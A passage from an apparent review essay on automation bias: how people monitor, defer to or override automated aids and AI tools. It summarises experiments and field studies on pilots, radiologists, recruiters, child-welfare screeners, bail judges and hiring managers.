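| Parasuraman and colleagues, 1992 | 24 adults | Missed 12.5% or 44% of malfunctions |
| Skitka, with and without an aid | 80 students | 12 of 100 events |
| Alberdi and colleagues | 39 film readers, 20 with the software | Half of the 30 cancers |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 mammograms |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 doctors | 3 of 6 cases for the group with flawed advice |

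The overall loss of accuracy in such an experiment is therefore a poor guide to the loss in a clinic. Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists were about 62% accurate over the 40 mammograms when 30% of the suggestions were wrong. If only 5% had been wrong and the radiologists had behaved the same way, they would have been about 77% accurate.

But participants might have behaved differently if errors had been rarer. A radiologist who meets one error a month has fewer chances to become suspicious than someone who meets one every few cases. Studies that plant errors may therefore overstate the total harm from automation bias while understating how likely a person is to miss any particular error. Parasuraman and colleagues expected complacency to limit performance after a total failure even if the automation had been 99% to 100% reliable, but they did not test reliability above 87.5%.

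### Do experience and training protect people?

Experience helped Dratsch's radiologists. The most experienced group, which was small, resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the others, but they still gave the wrong rating more often than the right one in those cases. Mosier's pilots were professionals, and she thinks their experience may have worked against them. Experience probably helps when a person judges independently and then compares their answer with the system's. It helps much less if they don't look at the evidence, or if they fill in what they expect from memory.

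In a second experiment, Skitka tested several kinds of instruction on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. The aid made the same number of errors as before, but in four simulated flights instead of eight. Some students were told only that they *could* check the aid's directions against the gauges and map. Others were told that they *must*, and a third group was also told about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them.

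Students in the first group followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, those who had to check followed 3.31, and those who had learned about the errors followed 2.59. Only the last group did significantly better. None of the training affected how many unannounced events the students missed. Neither adding the word "Verify" to every instruction nor having a second crew member made a difference to either kind of error.

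It makes sense that training would help more with errors of commission, because a wrong instruction gives students something to check at a particular moment. When the aid misses an event, nothing prompts them to check, so they have to watch the gauges all the time.

The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, but flawed advice still lowered their scores. Because the trial included no untrained doctors, it cannot show whether they would have done worse. Experiencing a system's failures directly seems to affect people more than a good record does, and some remedies use this effect.

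### Could it be sensible to check so little?

Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, objected to researchers inferring complacency from missed failures. In *Monitoring, Complacency, Scepticism and Eutactic Behaviour* (2003), he argues that a person with several things to watch should look at each one only as often as it needs. A reliable system needs few looks, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes miss a failure. A person is complacent only if they look less often than they should.

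This is a strong objection to the gauge experiments. Parasuraman and colleagues told participants to focus on steering and fuel because the gauges were automated, but also made them responsible for any malfunction the routine missed. An uncorrected malfunction lasted ten seconds, so a participant who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds would have caught only about a third of them, and might reasonably have thought the researchers wanted them to check that rarely. Moray's account also fits the good results when people had no other task, since looking at the gauges then didn't take attention away from anything else.

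Other details fit that explanation less well. The better of the steady routines left two malfunctions uncorrected in every ten minutes, so about one glance in 30 would have found one. The worse routine left seven, or about one glance in nine. People monitoring sensibly would therefore have checked the worse routine more often and caught a larger share of the malfunctions it missed, but the researchers found no sign of this. The groups were small, but the result suggests that people did not adjust their attention very finely to the risk.

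The advantage of changing reliability is harder to interpret. Over time, the changing routine missed malfunctions at the same rate as the average of the two steady ones. But when a system's behaviour is changing, each check also helps a person find out how good it currently is, so checking more often may have been sensible.

How much weight a reader should give to the marks made by mammography software depends on how accurate the software is. Suppose it marks 90% of cancers and leaves half of healthy mammograms unmarked. The absence of a mark then reduces the odds of cancer to a fifth of what they were. If the software instead misses half of all cancers, and still leaves half of healthy mammograms unmarked, the absence of a mark doesn't change the odds. A reader who is used to the better software will give the marks too much weight in an experiment that uses the worse software, even though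 the same habit would be right in the clinic.

To distinguish complacency from sensible sampling, an experiment has to record what people look at and how often, for instance by tracking their eyes or logging which readings they open. It also needs a standard for how often they should look. Researchers can calculate one if they know how often the system fails, how long each failure stays visible, and how much is lost with each look and each missed failure. Participants need to know these losses too, or they will substitute their own values. Parasuraman and Manzey accept that a standard is needed, and count monitoring as complacent only when it falls below some standard and performance suffers as a result.

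Recording where people look would not be enough to explain errors of commission, because a person may look and still defer to the system. Researchers also need to know what the person would have decided without the system and how much weight its answer deserved. Skitka's experiment comes closest to meeting this requirement, because her students knew that the gauges were always right. They therefore had no good reason to follow the aid once they had seen a gauge that contradicted it, though they could still have had a good reason not to look at the gauge.

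### Current AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, treats automation bias as a risk to human autonomy. It cites early evidence suggesting that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage people to trust outputs without enough scrutiny. The evidence on AI does seem early, since most of the evidence on monitoring comes from older kinds of automation and from short experiments.

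In one experiment they cite, 2,784 participants worked with AI suggestions on an annotation task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Effort is likely to matter a great deal with language models. Skitka's students could check their aid by glancing at another part of the screen, and they still followed most of its wrong instructions. A doctor checking a model's diagnosis may have to work through the whole case again.

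## Does a plainly weaker tool keep people alert?

Zerilli and colleagues cautiously accept plainly inferior tools because they expect people to keep watching them, and they think only generally dependable systems cause the control problem. But watchful staff are not enough to make a poor tool worth using. Officers at a worse passport gate have to catch enough of its extra errors to make up the difference. They also have to know that the gate is worse, or they have no reason to be warier of it than of a good one.

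### Watching a less reliable tool

In the gauge-watching experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people with a poor routine caught no more of its failures than people with a better one. Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson, of the University of Toronto, repeated this kind of experiment in *Considering Subjective Trust and Monitoring Behavior in Assessing Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (2004). They measured which failures people caught, how they monitored the routine, and how much they trusted it. Zerilli and colleagues cite their study as evidence that people detect more failures when automation is less reliable.

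May and colleagues found the same pattern in 1993. They also found that even when reliability was low, people noticed fewer errors than when they did the task by hand. A weak tool can therefore keep people more alert than a strong one does, but less alert than they would be with no tool.

In a larger and more recent experiment, *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people watched several automated displays at once. They caught roughly the same share of failures whether the automation was 70%, 85% or 95% reliable. They caught fewer when they were busier, and they overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms.

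One possible reason for the disagreement is that a person with a single tool has only one track record to learn, while a person with several must remember which ones to distrust. For example, a border officer supervising a row of gates may not give a gate with a dirty camera any more attention than the others.

### The recruiters

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, the Harvard researcher Dell'Acqua tested whether people's extra vigilance with a worse tool makes up for its extra errors. He hired 181 professional recruiters, gave each of them 44 applications for a software job, and asked them to decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

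Some recruiters worked alone. Others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or, as a benchmark, a supposed AI that gave the true answer. Dell’Acqua told them how accurate their AI was and let them practise with it on eight applications, with feedback after each. His main results come from the next 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

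| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of advice followed | None given | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

(The figures for recruiters with an AI combine the average for those without one and Dell’Acqua's estimates of each AI's effect.)

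Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 50% longer on each application than those working alone, and they followed its advice much less often than other recruiters followed the 85% AI. They were clearly more alert, but it is less clear whether they made better decisions. They were right one percentage point more often than recruiters with the better AI, and a gap of at least that size would appear by chance about half the time if the two AIs had the same effect. Their lead was larger on the score that also counts confidence, but it was only borderline statistically significant.

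Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique of the experiment, points out that the better AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own. The recruiters' interventions lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Recruiters with the weaker AI were about as accurate as that AI would have been alone, so their extra work barely improved the results.

Both AIs were also more accurate than the recruiters were on their own, one by a little and the other by a lot. The experiment supports the idea that people relax as a tool improves, but it can't show how they treat a tool that is worse than they are.

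The extra attention also faded. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent 12.5 seconds longer per application than unaided recruiters during the first 16 scored applications, and 7.8 seconds longer during the last 16. Their accuracy advantage held steady, so some of the drop may be due to practice rather than boredom. But the session lasted only about an hour, so it doesn't show what would happen with a caseworker, who may use the same tool for years.

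How much recruiters gained from each AI seemed to depend on their hiring experience. Those who described themselves as very experienced gained about 3 points from the 75% AI, while the rest gained less than half a point. With the 85% AI, the very experienced recruiters gained 1 point and the rest gained 2.5. Dell'Acqua suggests that experienced recruiters think more independently, which helps with a poor AI and hurts with a very good one. But these differences are quite uncertain, because the less experienced group had only about 49 recruiters, spread across four arrangements.

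### Alert, or only suspicious?

Dell’Acqua's figures make it possible to estimate how well recruiters chose which advice to override. With *a* again standing for the system's accuracy, *c* for the share of errors corrected and *f* for the share of right answers spoiled:

share followed = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − c)

share correct = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

Subtracting the first from the second and solving for *c* gives:

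c = ½ + (share correct − share followed) / 2(1 − a)

This means that recruiters with the 85% AI corrected about 52% of its errors and spoiled about 22% of its right answers, while those with the 75% AI corrected about 95% of its errors and spoiled about 31% of its right answers. Dell'Acqua does not make this calculation, which treats his statistical estimates as simple averages. The 95% is surprisingly high for people who were wrong in more than a quarter of cases when working alone. But the difference between the two groups is too large for rounding to explain.

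Out of every 100 applications, users of the 75% AI let through only about one of its errors, compared with seven for users of the 85% AI. They also overturned about 23 correct answers, compared with 18. Recruiters with the weaker AI were vigilant in the sense that Zerilli and colleagues care about, because they noticed its mistakes. But they were also suspicious of its good advice, which cancelled out most of the benefit.

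Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, separate how much people rely on an AI from how well they choose when to rely on it. In one of their examples, an AI is right in seven cases out of ten, and its user follows seven of its ten recommendations. If the user overrides the three wrong ones, every decision is right. If the user overrides three right ones instead, only four decisions are right, and overriding three at random gives an average of 5.8. The user looks equally alert each time, so an agency judging whether a poor tool keeps people usefully alert has to look at which outputs they override, not just how many.

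Schoeffer and colleagues also cite experiments by Dunning and colleagues (2024), in which people relied too much on a highly skilled AI and too little on a less skilled one. Relying too little is also a mistake, which the argument for plainly inferior tools tends to leave out.

### Why a better tool might do worse

Dell'Acqua uses a simple model to explain how improving an AI could make the final decisions worse. A recruiter can either follow the AI or make the effort to work out the answer herself. She would rather avoid the effort, so she makes it only when the AI's output leaves enough doubt. As the AI becomes more precise, fewer cases leave that much doubt, and she stops checking some in which it is still occasionally wrong. Some errors therefore get through unless the AI is either useless, so that she checks everything, or infallible, so that she has no need to check.

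This depends heavily on the assumption that effort always produces the right answer. Suppose people check every case until a tool's error rate falls below 10%, and then stop. Improving the tool from 80% to 92% accuracy would then end the checking. If people who check are right 95% of the time, final accuracy would fall from 95% to 92%, but if they are right only 85% of the time, it would rise from 85% to 92%.

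Dell'Acqua says the basic tension remains in a more realistic model where effort helps but doesn't guarantee the right answer. But the recruiters were right only 72% of the time on their own, so people like them would do better leaving the decision to a better AI than staying alert with a weaker one.

### How poor can a tool be and still help?

If distrusting a tool hurts people's performance, some tools may be so poor that people would do better without them. In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon tried to find how reliable an aid must be to help. They drew 35 data points from 20 studies of people working with imperfect diagnostic aids, such as alarms. Each point paired an aid's reliability with how much better or worse people did with it than without it. They fitted a straight line to the points, which crossed from harm to benefit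 at a reliability of about 70%.

The margin of error was about 14 percentage points, so the true crossing point could plausibly lie from 56% to 84%. An aid that is right 75% of the time, like Dell'Acqua's weaker AI, is well inside that range. The line also averages over very different tasks, each of which may have its own crossing point.

Reliability, like accuracy, is a poor guide to usefulness. If almost every bag is harmless, a baggage scanner that never raises an alarm is right almost every time. We also can't tell from a reliability of 70% whether the tool is worse than its user.

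Wickens and Dixon also found that an aid's reliability affected performance more when people had a heavy workload, which suggests that people rely on an aid more when they have less time to check it.

Later work is broadly consistent with some lower limit. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The two better aids improved people's ability to tell signals from noise, but the 60% aid did not.

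For some tasks, any tool unreliable enough for people to notice may be too unreliable to be worth checking.

### A child-welfare hotline

Laboratory participants usually know they are in an experiment, but Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides evidence from ordinary work. Since 2016, staff who answer its child-welfare hotline have used software that scores each report from 1 to 20, according to the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. Staff use the score and the details of the report to decide whether to investigate. If the score is high enough to make an investigation the default, they need a supervisor's approval to decide against one.

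A technical fault caused the software to calculate some of these scores from wrong inputs. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff had seen with the scores that the software should have shown. Staff had changed their decisions in response to the tool, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

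This is encouraging because the errors were real, not planted for an experiment. Staff could listen to the caller and look up the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit. But their being less likely to follow wrong scores does not show that they caught most of them. Zerilli and colleagues cite an account by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks in which Allegheny caseworkers felt tempted to adjust their own estimates of risk to match the model's. Both can be true if staff move towards the score in doubtful cases and resist it when the facts clearly contradict it.

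A later study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), also suggests the staff used their own judgment. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and white children in the rate of investigation, but the workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. In interviews, workers described looking at the whole case and adjusting for the algorithm's limits.

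The staff generally used the tool but caught some of its errors, apparently because those errors conflicted with other things they knew. None of this shows that a weak tool made anyone alert.

### A bail court

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, comes closer to testing an inferior system. At a first court hearing, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person without payment or require cash bail. The judge can consult the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that uses the person's age and criminal record to predict whether they will miss court or commit another crime. Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues randomised whether the judge received the score and its recommendation, and analysed the results in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024).

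Nobody knows what a person held in jail would have done if released. Randomising whether the judge saw a person's score partly solves this problem, because it makes the people whose scores the judge saw similar, on average, to the others. The researchers could therefore compare the two groups' outcomes to tell whether seeing the score changed the quality of the judge's decisions. The score never decided a case by itself, so they could only work out a range, consistent with their data, for how well it would have done alone.

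In the study, seeing the score did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's bail decisions. Replacing the judge with the score would have made them less accurate. The score was therefore worse than the judge at this part of the decision, and the judge did about as well with it as without it.

This result is mixed for Zerilli and colleagues. As they would predict, the judge did not hand the decision over to a worse tool. But the tool also failed to contribute something the judge lacked, which is the job they give to an inferior system. One likely reason is that judges can already see a defendant's age and record, so the score adds little except a consistent way of weighing them. The result may be different where a tool uses information the person doesn't have. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that, on average, combining people and AI improved results when the people were more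 accurate than the AI.

We also can't tell from the trial how alert the judge was. A judge who ignores every score is as accurate as one who follows some good scores and some bad ones, if the gains and losses cancel out.

### What does "plainly" have to mean?

Dell'Acqua's recruiters had little chance to learn from practice how good their AI was. In eight practice applications, the 75% AI would make two mistakes on average and the 85% AI would make 1.2. Most of what they knew must have come from the instructions. Collins noticed that, besides giving different percentages, the instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as performing "well" and making "some". He suspects that the words mattered more than the numbers, and proposes describing the better AI in the weaker terms to see whether its users become more careful.

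If he is right, people's alertness depends mostly on a tool's reputation, and its actual quality has little direct effect. An organisation could then keep people alert without using a worse tool by describing a good one modestly, though this would risk more needless overrides. More worryingly, a seller could make users less alert by describing a poor tool generously.

The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows how this could happen. Their supposed AI was fairly weak, right in 70% of the main cases, but it had made no mistakes in the practice cases, so it looked strong. The experiment had no group who practised on a more typical mix of good and bad suggestions, so we can't say how much the faultless practice cases contributed to the radiologists' errors.

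Seeing a machine fail may not be enough to keep people alert. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a room, then triggered a fire alarm with artificial smoke. Half of the people had just seen the robot guide them badly. All 26 still followed it in the emergency, though they could have left the way they came in. An emergency is unusual, and some people may have assumed that the robot had a special mode for it. But the experiment is a strong counterexample to the idea that people stop trusting a machine once they have seen it perform badly.

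People can be complacent about any system they believe is dependable, and sometimes about one they have good reason to doubt, so the claim that complacency arises only with dependable systems is too strong. The claim that people check a tool more when they know it is weak is better supported. Whether the extra checking leads to better decisions depends on exactly what they know about the tool.

A tool can be plainly weak overall, or its individual errors can be easy to spot. The recruiters knew that their AI was wrong in a quarter of cases but not which ones, and they rejected a lot of good advice along with the bad. The Allegheny staff had no general warning that some scores were faulty, but they could compare each score with what they knew about the family. A "70% accurate" sign on a passport gate would probably make an officer override it more often. Showing her the two photos that the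 gate compared would be more useful, because she could see when it had used the wrong one.

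## What happens when people have the final say over a more accurate system?

If a passport gate matches faces better than officers do, Zerilli and colleagues would keep the officers out of that decision. A common alternative is to let the system advise and a person decide. That person may do better than they would alone but worse than the system would alone.

### A hundred experiments

For *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched work published between January 2020 and June 2023 for experiments that reported how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone, and how well the two did together. They found 5,126 papers and kept 74, which describe 106 experiments and yield 370 comparisons. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after the AI gave its input.

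The experiments measured performance in many ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone (augmentation) | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
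| Together, against the better of the two (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Synergy when choosing among set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy when creating something, such as a text | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

An organisation that compared its staff's results before and after buying such a tool would usually see an improvement. It would have to test the tool alone to find out whether the tool was more accurate without the staff.

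Where the AI alone did better than people alone, people who used it beat unaided people by 0.74 but fell short of the AI by 0.54. Together, these gaps suggest that people with the final say got a little under 60% of the improvement they would have got by always deferring to the AI. This figure is rough because the two averages aren't on exactly the same scale.

The average loss stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when Vaccaro and colleagues left out each comparison, experiment or paper in turn, so it doesn't depend on any one of them. They found signs that journals had favoured studies with augmentation, so the 0.64 for augmentation may be too high, but they found no such signs for synergy. Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or the AI's confidence in it, made no significant difference to synergy or augmentation.

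The review's search ended in mid-2023, and about 85% of the comparisons involved choosing among set options, so it offers little evidence about people writing or programming with current language models. The split by relative ability may matter more over time, because an AI that improves at a task will eventually move that task from the row with a gain to the row with a loss, unless people change how they use it.

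### Fake reviews and birds

To explain the split, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than an AI at a task may also be better at judging when to trust it. They illustrate this with *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), which used the same design and equally accurate AIs for several tasks. Online workers either judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or identified birds from photographs. Each person had 30 items, and the researchers fixed the supposed AI's answers so that 22 were right.

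| | Fake reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Together | 69% | 90% |
| Change from the AI's 22 right answers | About 1.3 fewer | 5 more |
| Share of the AI's 8 errors corrected | Anywhere from 0% to 100% | At least 63% |
| Share of its 22 right answers spoiled | 6% to 42% | At most 14% |

(The last three rows are arithmetic from the percentages above them.)

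The people judging birds reached 90% accuracy, so they must have chosen well when to override the AI. Switching at random between their own answers and the AI's would have given them between 73% and 81%. The people judging reviews may have chosen no better than at random. They reached about 69%, which they would also have done by following the AI on a random three quarters of the reviews and their own opinion on the rest.

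So far this fits the explanation, but the details of the experiment fit it less well. Some participants saw only the AI's answers. Others also saw a note on ten of the items saying how often the AI was wrong about items of that kind. Judging by the differences Cabrera and colleagues report, the 69% and the 90% both come from people who saw the notes. Without the notes, the AI didn't significantly improve people's overall accuracy on either task. When the bird was one of two similar woodpeckers, people who saw the AI's answer without a note did worse than people who had no AI. People could evidently tell the woodpeckers apart, but they still accepted the AI's mistakes.

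The people judging reviews didn't need to know anything about hotel reviews to beat the AI. The notes appeared on very short reviews, where the AI was right 40% of the time, and on reviews with more than three exclamation marks, where it was right 20% of the time. A review is either genuine or fake, so reversing an answer that is usually wrong gives one that is usually right. Anyone who reversed the AI's answer whenever a note appeared, and followed it otherwise, would have got 26 of the 30 right, or 87%. Cabrera and colleagues think the participants did not know what to do with the warning. That is a failure to use information about the AI, and people better at spotting fake reviews could have made the same mistake.

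In a third task, classifying satellite images, people alone were right about 90% of the time, far more often than the AI, and having the AI made no significant difference to their accuracy. They noticed its errors without any notes, and its answers added little to what they could do alone.

The split between gains and losses could also arise if everyone were equally good at judging when to trust themselves. Suppose two people work with an AI that is right 75% of the time, on a task with several possible answers. Each feels sure about half of the cases, keeps her own answer in those, and takes the AI's answer in the rest. The first person is right in 95% of the cases where she feels sure and 65% of the others, so she is 80% accurate alone. With the AI she reaches 85%, which is synergy. The second is right in 70% of the cases where she feels sure and 40% of the others, so she is 55% accurate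 alone. With the AI she reaches 72.5%, which is much better than she does alone but worse than the AI does alone. Both people are 30 points more accurate when they feel sure, but the same rule leaves the second less accurate than the AI because she is right less often than the AI even when she feels sure.

Vaccaro and colleagues offer their explanation as a hypothesis, and it may be true of some tasks. To test it, researchers would need to measure how well people choose which answers to override, separately from how well they do the task themselves.

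### Radiologists with an AI's opinion

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the two. The economists asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of former patients and state the probability that each patient had various conditions. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, the X-ray with an AI's probabilities, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, or all three. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and had no access to the clinical history.

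Most of the radiologists read 60 patients, 15 in each of the four conditions. A smaller group in Vietnam read the same 60 patients four times, once in each condition, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget what they had seen. Another group read 50 patients without the AI and then with it. The last two designs show how each radiologist's opinion of the same patient changed when the AI's output was available.

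Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers had five chest specialists assess every patient and counted a condition as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreement with those five. Because the specialists had read the clinical histories, this measure puts an AI that sees only the X-ray at some disadvantage and may overstate the accuracy of radiologists who read the same histories.

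The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' stated probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history did make them more accurate, reducing their average distance from the specialists' verdict by 4%, so radiologists have useful information that the AI lacks. They also took 4% longer when they used the AI.

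The AI's predictions had no effect on average because the gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists did better when the AI confidently predicted that a condition was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure themselves, but worsened the performance of those who were already confident that nothing was wrong.

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combine the two opinions. It works with odds, so that a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4. It also uses the likelihood ratio of the AI's output, which is how many times as likely that output is for a patient with the condition as for one without it. In the version that fits best:

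log(final odds) = 0.88 × log(radiologist's own odds) + 0.26 × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output)

If the two opinions were independent evidence, both weights should be 1. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a condition at 20%, then sees an AI output that is ten times as likely if the condition is present as if it is absent. The correct weights would raise her estimate to 71%, but the estimated weights raise it to only 35%.

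The first error is giving the AI too little weight. A person who makes only this error adjusts her judgment in the right direction, but not far enough, so the AI still helps her. The harm comes from a second error, which is treating the AI's output as independent evidence when her opinion and the AI's come largely from the same X-ray.

Suppose an AI estimates a 30% chance that a patient has fluid or pus in the lungs, compared with 10% for the average patient. On its own, that estimate is a reason for concern. But suppose the radiologist has already seen a large cloudy patch on the X-ray and put the probability at 80%. She should expect the AI to give a high figure for that X-ray, so an estimate of only 30% should make her less worried. If she treats the estimate as independent of what she saw, it will make her more worried. The radiologists in the experiment made this kind of mistake. When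 the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, they gave higher probabilities with the AI than without it, although the best use of both opinions would have lowered them.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that treating the AI as independent of their own reading pointed radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of cases, where the AI made them less accurate. In another 25%, the assumption pointed them in the right direction without taking them too far, and their accuracy improved substantially. In the remaining half, it pointed them in the right direction but could take them too far, and their accuracy fell slightly.

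In the experiments on automation bias, by contrast, radiologists and pilots gave a system's wrong answers too much weight. Both findings can be true, because a radiologist who gives an AI only a quarter of the weight it generally deserves still gives it too much in a case where it moves her away from the right answer.

The AI improved the average accuracy of 48% of the radiologists. Neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted which radiologists would benefit. This is some evidence against the idea that people who are better at a task are better at using advice, although skilled radiologists have less room to improve. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis by Martin (2026) that found larger gains among radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy.

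### Judges and hiring managers

Two studies of real decisions suggest that most people override a system badly even when their decisions have consequences, though they may override it less casually than participants in an experiment do.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges who decide whether to release people before trial and can override an algorithm's recommendation. They developed statistical methods to account for the missing outcomes of people the judges detained. When overriding the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most of those did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to rely more on relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking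 recent events.

In Dane County, by contrast, replacing the judge with the risk score would have made decisions less accurate. The two results come from different places, algorithms and methods, so neither settles whether judges in general should have the final say.

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li examined 15 firms that introduced a computerised test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire whomever they liked. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed in their jobs about 15% longer. But among managers with similar applicant pools, those who more often chose a yellow applicant over an available green one hired workers who left sooner.

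If the managers had mostly been acting on something they saw in interviews, their exceptions should have improved the results. Managers may also care about more than how long a hire stays, such as whether the hire is pleasant to customers. The comparison shows only the average result, so some exceptions were surely good.

A court or firm might try to give the final say only to the minority who use it well. But it would first need enough past overrides with known outcomes to tell skill from luck, and a judge who rarely overrides the system would take years to make enough of them.

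### Why do people intervene?

In-Mind gives three reasons why people overrule better systems: a need to contribute, a low opinion of the system, and a preference for human advice. The evidence for these reasons is uneven.

In-Mind considers the need to contribute the most important reason, but it offers no study in support. It points out that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so people may feel that they are neglecting their duty if they simply approve every answer. The idea is plausible, but Skitka's students made more errors when they felt that their aid relieved them of responsibility, so responsibility can also make people check where checking is needed. Agarwal and colleagues considered whether fear of liability made their radiologists unwilling to rule a condition out. If it had, the radiologists would have raised their estimates in response to the AI but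 never lowered them. They did lower them when the AI was confident that a condition was absent.

There is better evidence that people underestimate systems. The students in Skitka's study, for instance, thought their aid missed more events than it did. But a low opinion of the AI can't fully explain why the radiologists in the study by Agarwal's team gave it far too little weight, because only 16% of them thought it was inaccurate and only 13% thought it was unlikely to be useful in practice.

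For the third reason, In-Mind cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021) in which doctors received advice about chest X-rays. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they believed it came from an AI, but wrong advice made the doctors' diagnoses less accurate under either label. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists say they trust colleagues more than AI, but weaker evidence that this affects their diagnoses.

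People may also overrule a better system without any special motive, just because they disagree with it. If their mistakes are independent, a person who judges reviews correctly 55% of the time and an AI that is right 73% of the time will disagree about nearly half of the reviews. The AI will be right in about 69% of those disagreements, but each one looks to the person like a mistake by the AI. To accept the AI's answer, she would have to distrust her own reading of the review in favour of an answer whose reasons she may not be able to see.

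### Could they have known better?

A common objection to this research is that the experiments give people little chance to do well. Berger and colleagues found that only ten of the 74 studies in the review told participants the right answers. In their comparison, average synergy was −0.17 in studies without this feedback and +0.12 in studies with it. The interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.69, so the difference could be substantial or zero.

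Feedback made a bigger difference when people also saw explanations of the AI's answers. Average synergy was +0.30 with explanations and feedback, but −0.31 with explanations alone. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Perhaps people can learn from an explanation only if they later find out whether the answer was right. Otherwise, the explanation may just make the AI more convincing or give people more to dispute.

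Only 24 comparisons combined explanations with feedback, and the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the others in ways that also affect synergy. The direction of the result stayed the same when Berger and colleagues adjusted for each factor in the original review, one at a time. They still call for experiments that vary feedback deliberately.

The experiment with reviews and birds gives some support to the idea that people need time. Participants who saw the notes became more accurate by about 0.6 percentage points per review. If they improved steadily, their accuracy rose from around 60% at the start of the session to around 78% at the end, above the AI's 73%, even though they averaged 69%. The analysis was exploratory and included about 25 people, but it shows how an average over a short session can hide learning.

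Feedback is also scarce in many of the jobs these experiments are meant to represent. A judge does not find out what a detained person would have done if released, and a manager never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed. An experiment without feedback may therefore be a fair guide to how well people will do in such jobs, even if it underestimates how well they could do with feedback.

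Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) make a more basic criticism in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. They argue that before calling people's decisions flawed, researchers should ask whether a perfectly rational person could have worked out the best response from what the participants were told. If someone takes an umbrella because she hears that rain is likely, and the day stays dry, the outcome doesn't show that she decided badly. To judge her decision, we have to know what she knew about the weather and how much she minds getting wet.

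A participant working with an AI similarly needs to know how common each outcome is, how the AI's answers relate to the outcomes, and how the researchers will score her own answers. If the researchers don't tell her how they count mistakes, she has to guess, and other participants may guess differently. Hullman and colleagues checked 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of those 39 gave participants enough of this information in at least one version of the experiment.

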